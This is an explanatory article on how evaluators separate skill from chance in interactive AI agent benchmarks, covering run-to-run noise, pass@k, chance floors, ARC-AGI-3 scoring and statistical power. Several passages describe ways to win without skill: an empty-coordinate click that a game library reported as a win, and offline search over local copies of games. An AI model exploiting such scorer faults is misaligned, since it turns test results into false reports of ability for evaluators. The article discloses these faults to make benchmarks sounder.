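# Separating skill from chance in interactive tests of AI agents

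## What separates skill from chance when an agent attempts a task?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, click on web pages, edit files or play a game. Developers and outside evaluators test agents in interactive environments such as games, code repositories, websites and simulated computer networks, where an agent takes many steps and each step affects what comes next. The same agent can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when no one has deliberately changed anything. A program can also pass some tests by trial and error, without understanding the task. Separating skill from chance means working out how much of a score depends on what the agent can do.

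Public leaderboards rank models by such scores, often on differences of a few percentage points. The scores also matter for safety. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, depend on accurate measurement. Most of the tools for separating skill from chance come from statistics and psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities with tests.

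### One agent, two runs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. One issue asks for a change to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that would let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, the component that splits long lists into pages. Automated tests decide whether the change works.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly gave this problem to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, working through a small program named nano-agent. Two attempts began with the same 93 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. They diverged at the 94th, where one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model looked inside a single file and failed after putting the new code in the wrong place,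 which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place for the change and passed.

Nano-agent is a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context (the text the model receives) and passes its actions to the environment. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, so changing either one makes a different agent. The Django problem with its tests is a task, which is one separately scored unit of a benchmark. Psychometricians would call it an item. Each complete attempt at a task is a run. Other writers call a run a "trial", and many describe variation between runs as variation "across seeds", even when nobody set a seed (the number that fixes a random process).

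Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, reduces every evaluation to a table with one row per agent, one column per task and a result in each cell. Evaluators commonly run each agent once per task, so each cell records a single pass or fail. With only one run, the cell for Qwen3-32B on the Paginator task could have recorded either result.

### Where randomness enters

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the setting used for both Django runs, the software always takes the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

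Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same request. Because computers round, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that tiny difference can decide between them. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though the server ran more slowly.

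A difference in phrasing that would be cosmetic in a short answer can lead an agent to a different patch, because each token affects the next command, and the command's output affects the reasoning that follows.

The environment adds its own randomness. A game may deal cards or generate a new map by design. Variation can also be accidental, as when a website responds slowly or an outside service refuses further requests. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, also count retry and timeout rules and ambiguous task wording as sources of randomness.

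Other players can also affect the outcome, whether they are opponents in a game or customers in a chat. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents handle shop and airline requests from a customer simulated by a second language model. The database was deterministic, and the designers wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database counted as correct, but the customer's phrasing still changed from run to run.

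Infrastructure faults can also cause failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated computing environments where agents work. Most of those errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Removing the memory and processor limits cut the error rate from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly removed noise. Beyond that, it made the test easier because agents began to succeed with heavy methods that had previously failed for lack of resources.

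The last source of chance is the scorer. A test suite usually returns the same verdict on the same code, but a language model acting as judge may not. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model as judge, so the variation they measured can include variation from the judge as well as the agent.

### A run as a draw

Evaluators rarely trace all these sources for each run. Instead, they treat the run as a random draw that passes with probability p, the success rate. This rate applies to one agent on one task under fixed conditions, including the time limit and the number of steps. Runs must also be independent, with no files or memories carried over and no drift in conditions, and this requirement can fail in practice. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the servers.

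Three measures follow from p. The probability of passing on a single run is pass@1, which is just p. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that passes a task half the time has a 0.97 chance of passing at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 0.03 chance of passing all five (pass^5). Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep one that works. An airline needs its booking agent to get it right for every customer, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of use.

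In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has only c passes in n runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that substituting c/n for p in the formula for pass@k gives an answer that is too low on average. Counting subsets avoids this bias. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n, that contain only passes. The estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one pass. With five passes in ten runs, only one of the 252 possible groups of five is all passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.4%, well below the true 3% for an agent with p = 0.5. Six passes would have given 2.4% and seven 8.3%. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but ten runs are clearly too few to estimate pass^5 reliably.

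A benchmark's score averages over tasks, so it can hide how consistently an agent performs on each one. Two agents can both score 50% when one passes every task half the time and the other always passes the same half of the tasks. Their pass^5 scores, which measure the chance of passing a task in all five of five runs, are 3% and 50%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue against reporting accuracy alone for this reason. They propose a consistency score for each task, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. It is 0 when the agent passes half the time and 1 when it always passes or always fails. Real agents fall between these extremes. The 2024 model GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run and about 25% in all eight of eight runs. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, the second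 figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have been close to certain on some tasks and poor on others.

### Noisy tasks and chance-driven tasks

A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k shows that an agent's outcomes vary but not why, since for any one task both measures depend only on the success rate p. Bjarnason and colleagues read such a gap as a sign that success depends on "stochastic exploration", meaning lucky choices among possible paths. But an agent might succeed 50% of the time because it is guessing between two doors, or because it has half mastered a difficult repair. Distinguishing these cases requires testing a second agent of different ability.

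| Task | Weak agent passes | Strong agent passes | Varies between runs | Separates the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| B | 20% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 100% | 100% | No | No |

Suppose each agent attempts task B once. There is a 64% chance that the strong agent passes and the weak one fails, a 4% chance of the reverse, and a 32% chance that they tie. When the results differ, the strong agent is therefore 16 times as likely to be the one that passed. On task A, the results differ half the time, and each agent is equally likely to be the one that passed. Extra runs of B help reveal the gap between the agents' pass rates of 80% and 20%, but even a hundred extra runs of A would only give a more precise estimate of the pass rate that both agents share.

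A task is noisy if its result varies between runs, and chance-driven if its success rate barely changes with the agent's ability. Task A is both, while Task B is only noisy.

Task C is a game that any agent can win by pressing one key repeatedly. "Chance-driven" is a slightly awkward name for it because nothing about it is random, but a win shows as little about ability as a win on task A. Task C also gets a perfect consistency score, so an evaluator who kept only tasks with repeatable results would keep C and throw out B.

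There may be a real case of task C. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, reports that a very small model, with half a billion parameters, won the same game in all eight runs. The model's first move was to select a cell, and the game software logged an error immediately before declaring a win. Liew suspects that the software counted the error as a victory but has not confirmed it. If so, the wins resulted from a bug and are not evidence of skill.

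Agents can also have identical success rates on a task that requires skill. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Those tasks may require a lot of skill that every agent in the comparison had. Success rates are also identical when every agent fails, and the task itself may be at fault. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that a 0% success rate for a frontier model over many runs is usually a sign of a broken task. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, were broken. The Terminal-Bench maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and afterwards no task remained unsolved.

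Telling these cases apart takes three measurements. The first is the chance floor, which is how often a policy with no understanding of the task succeeds within the allowed number of steps. It distinguishes task C, where the floor is 100%, from a task that is merely easy for today's models. It also helps interpret the weak agent's 20% success rate on task B, which shows no skill if random play passes just as often, but real though inconsistent ability if the floor is zero. The second is the variation between runs, which determines how many runs are needed to detect a difference. The third is the slope of success against ability, which item response theory draws as a curve for each task. Only this slope distinguishes A from B.

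### Informed exploration and blind search

Exploration makes it hard to estimate how well an agent could do by chance, because trying things out can be either a substitute for skill or a use of it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the winning conditions by playing. An agent must make speculative moves to get anywhere, but a good explorer chooses them for what they will reveal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instructs its agent to try each action, watch its effect, note which actions are reversible, and trust the observation when it contradicts an expectation. Blind search also tries actions, but it doesn't use what it has seen to choose the next one.

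How much that difference matters depends on the step budget. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle in which the agent sets a row of true-or-false switches and learns only how many hidden conditions it has met. The most valuable condition needs k particular switches to be right at once, so a random guess meets it with probability 2^−k. With k = 5 and 48 guesses, blind guessing succeeds 78% of the time. An agent that has worked out which five switches matter, and never repeats a combination, needs at most 32 guesses, so it always succeeds. With k = 10 and the same budget, an equally careful agent succeeds 4.7% of the time and blind guessing 4.6%. Of these two versions, only the one with k = 5 leaves much room for skill at 48 guesses.

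JafariRaviz and colleagues also found that models up to GPT-5, now well behind the frontier, did worse than search rules a few lines long. Given 36 queries to find the highest reward in a branching tree, GPT-5 collected 58% of the maximum and a simple rule collected 94%. That rule picks branches at random but favours those that have given high rewards so far. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests a program that has no language model and systematically tries the actions that look most promising. The program solved more levels than random play. Whether such a program belongs in the chance floor is a judgement call, and a strict evaluator who includes it will credit agents with less skill.

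Counting an agent's actions helps separate skill from chance when a pass or fail result is not enough. With Fable 5, the system in *Schema* (2026) finished all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, each in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 57% of the human total across 183 levels. That efficiency is hard to explain by blind search. A pass under a generous step limit could reflect either skill or chance, and a low consistency score doesn't settle which. Mustahsan and colleagues caution that some tasks legitimately require exploration, so even a sound benchmark can give unstable results.

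The Paginator runs involved both skill and luck. Two phrasings were almost equally likely, and by chance one run went to a single file and the other to a whole directory. Turning that directory's contents into a working patch took skill, because a program typing at random would not have done it.

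## How often can an agent succeed without understanding the task?

Blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question gets about a quarter of the answers right. The chance success rate on an interactive task is harder to work out, because it depends on how many actions the agent can choose from, how many sequences of actions succeed, and how long the agent may keep trying. Evaluators therefore have to measure it by running blind policies, which are rules for choosing actions without any understanding of the task, under the same step limit and scorer as the real agent.

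### Blind policies

Picking every action at random, the obvious blind policy, can miss tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. In τ-bench, some simulated airline customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, so an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent issuing random commands would probably have passed fewer, since some of the commands would have altered a booking.

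Random play also almost never finds a solution that consists of pressing one key repeatedly. With five keys, the chance of pressing a given key 50 times in a row is about 1 in 10^35, so no realistic number of random runs would show that a player can win this way. In a game without randomness, five runs that each repeat a different key would show it.

The floor for a task is the highest success rate among all policies that act without understanding it. Testing more of these policies can only raise the measured floor, so any measurement is a lower bound on the true floor. An evaluator can subtract the measured floor from a score or use it as the guessing parameter in item response theory.

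Reinforcement learning researchers tried a broader family of blind policies before language-model agents existed. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) gave small neural networks random weights and tested them, untrained, on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each network reacts to the same situation in the same way every time. In a large sample, some networks will effectively repeat one action, and a few will happen to push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning. Enough of the untrained networks did well to show that a few popular benchmarks were trivial. However, picking the best of thousands of random networks is a search, much like pass@k with a very large k. The relevant floor for an agent that gets a single run is the share of networks that succeed.

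An agent's chance of succeeding without understanding the task depends as much on which actions it can choose from as on how it chooses. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where players must work out each game's rules themselves, some games offer only four arrow keys, while others let the player click on any of 4,096 cells. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* reports that a random agent with 4,000 actions per game solved three levels across three games. When it still chose at random but clicked only on visible single-colour shapes, it solved seven levels in two of those games alone, more than doubling the chance baseline.

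A floor of zero is hard to establish. If a blind policy fails in all of N independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, because a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of failing every time (the "rule of three"). After 300 straight failures, the floor could still be 1%.

### How the floor rises with the step budget

A longer step limit gives a blind policy more attempts within a single run. If one attempt succeeds with probability q and there is room for m of them, the formula for pass@k gives the chance of at least one success:

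1 − (1 − q)^m

The attempts must be independent, as they are when a level restarts from the same state and the policy remembers nothing.

A policy that remembers what it has tried gains even more from extra steps. The program in *Graph-Based Exploration* maps the states it has visited and heads for the nearest untried action. It solved 19 of 52 levels with 4,000 actions per game, and a median of 30 with up to 96,000. The 11 extra levels came from the larger budget, not from a better understanding of the games. An agent's score should therefore be compared with a floor measured at the same budget. Agents that call a language model before every move often have far smaller budgets than simple programs.

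### Random search in the ARC-AGI-3 preview

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-3, released three preview games in July 2025 and ran a competition on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

| Agent | How it chose actions | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Random, guided by a network that predicted which actions would change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
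| Blind Squirrel | Search over a map of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search over a map of visited states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random, guided by fixed rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model writing small programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play combined with a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
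| Tomas Engine | Language model, often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

GuidedRandomAgent finished more than twice as many levels as Fluxonian and received little more than a quarter of its score. The score compares the actions an agent spent on each completed level with the number a person needed, so a level that falls after thousands of blind moves earns almost nothing. Tomas Engine finished a single level and still came out ahead of GuidedRandomAgent. (Dividing actions by levels in the table doesn't recover this efficiency, because the totals include moves spent on levels that the agent never finished.)

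*Graph-Based Exploration* reports that a purely random agent with 4,000 actions per game finished six levels of the same hidden games. Fluxonian finished five with about as many actions, so its level count is not evidence of skill. Its efficiency score suggests that it had some skill, but that score comes from one official run, and the comparison is incomplete without an efficiency score for the random agent.

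ARC Prize concluded that a few of the preview games were too easy for random search. It classified the four agents that finished the most levels as "smart random".

### Screening levels for lucky wins

The full benchmark came out in March 2026 with 135 games, 25 of them public. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the checks that each game had to pass. One required that a random player complete no levels within 50,000 moves. Another required that a random player complete no levels after the first within 1,000,000 moves. A separate million-move run was mainly for finding crashes and other defects.

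A run like this is stronger evidence when attempts are shorter, because it contains more of them. If a level restarts after 100 moves, a million moves make 10,000 attempts. If all of them fail, the rule of three puts the random win rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The shorter run of 50,000 moves would make only 500 attempts and put the rate below about 0.6%.

ARC Prize also estimated win probabilities from the structure of the games. A program starts from a level's opening state, tries every available action, records the resulting states, and repeats this from every new state. When two routes reach the same state, it merges them. The result is a graph with states as points and actions as arrows.

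This graph determines the chance that a random player wins. A winning state has probability 1 and a lost state has probability 0. The probability for any other state is the average over the states its actions lead to. If one of four actions leads to a state with a 20% chance of winning and the other three lead to certain defeat, the chance is 5%. When a graph is too large to complete, counting every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound.

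Under ARC Prize's threshold, a random policy should win a level no more than once in 10,000 plays. The first level of ls20, a game from the 2025 preview, has a random win probability of exactly 1 in 355, well above that threshold. A random policy has an even chance of winning the level at least once in about 246 independent plays, compared with about 6,930 for a level exactly at the threshold.

ARC Prize tolerates such levels because the opening level of each game is a tutorial. The games have no instructions, so players have to learn what the controls do from this level. This requires a level so simple that players occasionally win it by accident.

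The threshold applies only to random play. A level that a player could win by pressing one key 50 times would easily meet it, since random play almost never produces that sequence. Excluding such levels requires a separate test with policies that repeat a single action.

### What a lucky win is worth

The scoring rules limit the credit for any lucky wins that get past these checks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, in its November 2026 version, gives the score for a completed level as

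(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline for that level and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Without the square they would earn 50% and 10%.

Later levels also carry more weight. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a seven-level game such as ls20, the tutorial counts for 1/28 of the score and the last level for a quarter. An agent that finishes only the tutorial can score at most 3.6% on the game, however fast it is.

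The April 2026 technical report adds a cut-off on the official leaderboard. An agent must stop once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize introduced the limit to save money, since running one frontier model through the whole set cost tens of thousands of dollars. The November scoring rules don't include the cut-off, so it may no longer apply.

The opening level of ls20 shows how much each rule lowers the score for random play. Suppose that every random play uses as many actions as a person's solution. The cut-off then allows five plays, and the chance that at least one wins is 1.4%. A win on the first play would earn full credit, and a win on the fifth would earn 4%. Averaged over all outcomes, random play earns 0.41% of the credit for the level, or about 0.015% of the credit for the game. Removing the cut-off raises the average for the level only to 0.46%.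 Removing the square as well raises it to 1.7%. So the squared ratio lowers the score most on a single level, and the weights lower it most for the game as a whole. The cut-off makes the test cheaper to run but has little effect on the score.

Luck could also enter through the human baseline. At first, h was the number of actions the second-best person needed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level in which an early choice, made before the player could know better, could rule out the shortest route. A person who happened to choose well then set a standard that skill alone couldn't meet. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median person on each level. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer keeps a player who is otherwise faster than humans below a perfect score. Together, the changes added about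 half a percentage point to scores.

These rules still allow one kind of blind search. They count only moves in the scored game as actions, not reasoning or simulation, so anyone with a copy of a game can try millions of moves in the copy and then play only the sequence that won. This is easy with the public games, because ARC Prize distributes software that runs games locally at more than 2,000 frames per second. It has also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions. The official leaderboard, however, uses hidden games.

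### Scores since the release

When the benchmark launched, four frontier models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on the 55 hidden games of the official leaderboard. In a six-level game, the shortest that the design rules allow, finishing the tutorial at human speed earns 1/21 of the game's score, which adds 0.087 percentage points to the average over 55 games. Grok-4.20's 0.10% was equivalent to finishing about one tutorial at that speed, and the leading 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, to finishing about six. One or two tutorials more or less could have changed the order of the models. Still, all four scores were above the roughly 0.02% that random play would average if every tutorial were as easy to win by accident as the one in ls20.

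Those figures are now out of date. The Decoder reported a record of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2% and that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the scaffold that preserved reasoning.

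Chance cannot explain results like GPT-6 Astra's. With its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Random search is also no longer a leading approach in the competition for open-source systems, where entries play hidden games without internet access. According to ARC Prize, language models drove all three winners of the prize round that closed in June 2026. Better screening of the games may partly explain this change, as may the models' large improvement since the preview.

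### The claim that trivial strategies win every public game

In May 2026, two months after the release, Liew claimed that all 25 public games can be beaten without intelligence. According to Liew, a single blind action beats ten of the games, and a click beats five more once a model has seen what clicking does. Another eight take one action repeated 50 to 200 times. Of the remaining two, one takes 30 or more presses of the same key and the other takes varied exploration. If this were right, the chance floor of the public set would be at or near 100%, given enough steps and the right choice of key.

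Part of the case involves a software fault rather than gameplay. When Liew sent a click without the coordinates it requires, the game engine raised an error, and the library around the engine reported the error as a win. This happened in 18 of the 25 games, on a local copy of the software. Liew discloses the fault as a vulnerability and recommends a fix, but has not confirmed that the exploit works on the competition server.

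The wins from a single action look like the same fault, although Liew presents them as legitimate play and states that the agent's own runs never used empty coordinates. Human results published by ARC Prize show that each public game has six to ten levels. Each level takes at least one move, so one action could finish a tutorial at most, not a whole game. Yet Liew's agent scored 0.2116 for winning four of 25 games, which is exactly what it would score if those four games each earned the maximum of 1.15² and the rest earned zero. Under the official rules, finishing one level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21 of that game's score.

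Liew's own baseline raises the same doubt. A random agent with 200 actions per game won none of the 25 games. If a single ordinary action won ten of those games, the random agent should have won at least one of them.

The results of stronger models are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Liew lists the game cd82 among those a player can win with one well-informed click. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that, as of late July, no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level of cd82. In ARC Prize's study, eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished all six levels.

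The repeated-action wins are harder to rule out by counting moves, because 50 to 200 moves could be enough for several levels. Some are still implausible. Liew reports a win in tu93, a nine-level maze game with guards and moving patrols, after 50 presses of one key. ARC Prize's checks with random play can't confirm or rule out these wins, because they would have missed a solution of this kind. Replaying the eight sequences and counting the completed levels would settle the question.

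Another score in Liew's paper seems to be too high by a factor of 100. Liew reports that a separate competition entry scored 0.30 and reads this as 30%, well above the 12.58% that won the preview. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists the winner of the June prize round at 1.21 on the same competition's scale, and a later entry at 16.53. A score of 30% in May would have been about 25 times the June winner's score, so Liew's 0.30 is almost certainly 0.30%.

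As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's change log had no entry about the empty-coordinate fault, though the foundation could have fixed it without listing it. Liew experimented only on the public games and treats the hidden ones as the real test. High scores on the public games are already weak evidence of understanding because local copies and recorded solutions exist, whether or not the claim about single keys is correct. Banwait lists several self-reported public scores close to 100%. One of the June prize winners told ARC Prize that results on the public games had not reliably predicted the score on the hidden ones.

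## Does the same agent get the same score when it is tested again?

An agent can score well above the chance floor and still get a different score on the next run. Psychologists check for the same problem in people by giving a group the same test twice. If the people who did best the first time also do best the second time, the test has high test-retest reliability.

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, treats every result as a sum:

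observed score = true score + error

An agent's true score is the average it would reach over an endless series of runs under the same conditions. The error is whatever pushed one particular run above or below that average. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

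If the errors are independent, this is also the expected correlation between two rounds of testing. "True" here means only "repeatable", so if a software bug gives an agent a win on every run, that win is part of its true score.

Researchers often use "reliability" to mean only the size of the error, a confusion that Krajcsi (2026) tries to clear up in *Reliability and statistical power*. Reliability also depends on how much the members of the group differ. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability is 0.99. If the agents are close rivals whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.5. This is why some famous psychological effects are easy to reproduce but useless for ranking people, a puzzle that Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) describe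 in *The reliability paradox*. For example, nearly everyone is slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, but people differ too little in how much they slow down for the test to rank them reliably.

Averaging several runs raises reliability, because it divides the error variance by the number of runs and leaves the true scores alone. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for k runs when a single run has reliability r:

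reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the close rivals, with r = 0.5, averaging four runs raises r to 0.8. The formula assumes that errors are independent between runs. If a slow server affects all four runs, averaging will not remove its effect.

### Ten runs of each coding agent

To measure the error for coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

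| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

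The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This range tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. Its median across configurations was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two laboratories that each ran the same agent once would get scores at least 2 points apart about a third of the time, and at least 3 points apart about 16% of the time. Leaderboard gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

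Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation for any of the six agents. The standard deviation was higher for four of them, but with only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore test a weaker agent without getting a steadier score.

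Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, since an early difference has more time to grow, but they tested only one benchmark. Runs that diverge can still reach the same result. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents as they operate a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra successfully cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five runs, using from two to seven batches of actions per run.

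### How many runs a comparison needs

A power analysis turns the size of the error into a number of runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at about 9 runs per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. Halving the difference quadruples the work, and 36 runs of SWE-bench Verified are 18,000 attempts for each agent. For their steadiest configuration 8 runs would be enough to detect 1 point, and for their noisiest it would take 51.

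Few evaluators run each task close to 36 times. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper comparisons of coding agents, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five runs per task. On a benchmark as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, five runs per task would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

Smaller benchmarks need more runs because averaging over fewer tasks removes less noise. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 90 runs per agent. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates how large a gap between two agents must be to detect it with one run each on 48 SWE-bench tasks. If the agents disagree on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first drops below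 5% at m = 6. Six tasks out of 48 are 12.5 points, so no smaller observed gap can count as significant. Real agents each win some of the disagreements, and in simulations that allow for this, the true gap must be 20.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more tasks or on more runs of each task. For n tasks with T runs each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

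(variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × T)

The budget fixes n × T, so only the first term can shrink, and adding tasks shrinks it. If tasks differ five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This advice is for evaluators who want to generalise to similar tasks outside the benchmark. The run counts from the power analysis support a narrower claim about which agent is better on the benchmark's own tasks.

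### What the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 measures

With R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So in a typical set of five runs, it passed 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. That last figure is exactly the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. (The largest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues highlight, 24.9 points, is a different one: the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.)

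They attribute such gaps to "stochastic exploration rather than deterministic problem-solving capability", but the size of a gap depends only on success rates, not on the reasons for them. Few people would call an agent lucky if it passes a task nine times in ten, yet its pass@5 is nearly 100% and its pass^5 is 59%.

The paper's own results also point to competence. With nano-agent, the three models solved 16%, 31% and 64% of the same tasks at their recommended temperatures. If luck decided most outcomes, changing the model could not have quadrupled the success rate. DeepSWE-preview did much worse at temperature 0, where it samples fewer alternatives. This is a better argument for exploration, but the drop could have other causes, such as the model getting stuck in repetition. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings, though this was a weak test because its recommended temperature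 is only 0.2. The gap is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for retries.

### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

An agent can get the same total score twice while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual parts of a user interface, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on each of two runs. But 17.3% of the 278 tasks had a different outcome the second time, which means 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

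Newer models are not always more consistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared five runs per task for five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of the tasks had both passes and failures. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four runs. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. It passed 42 tasks in all five runs, failed six in all five, and passed the other two four times each. Most of those tasks were either easy for it or beyond its ability, and results vary little between runs when the success rate is near 0 or 1.

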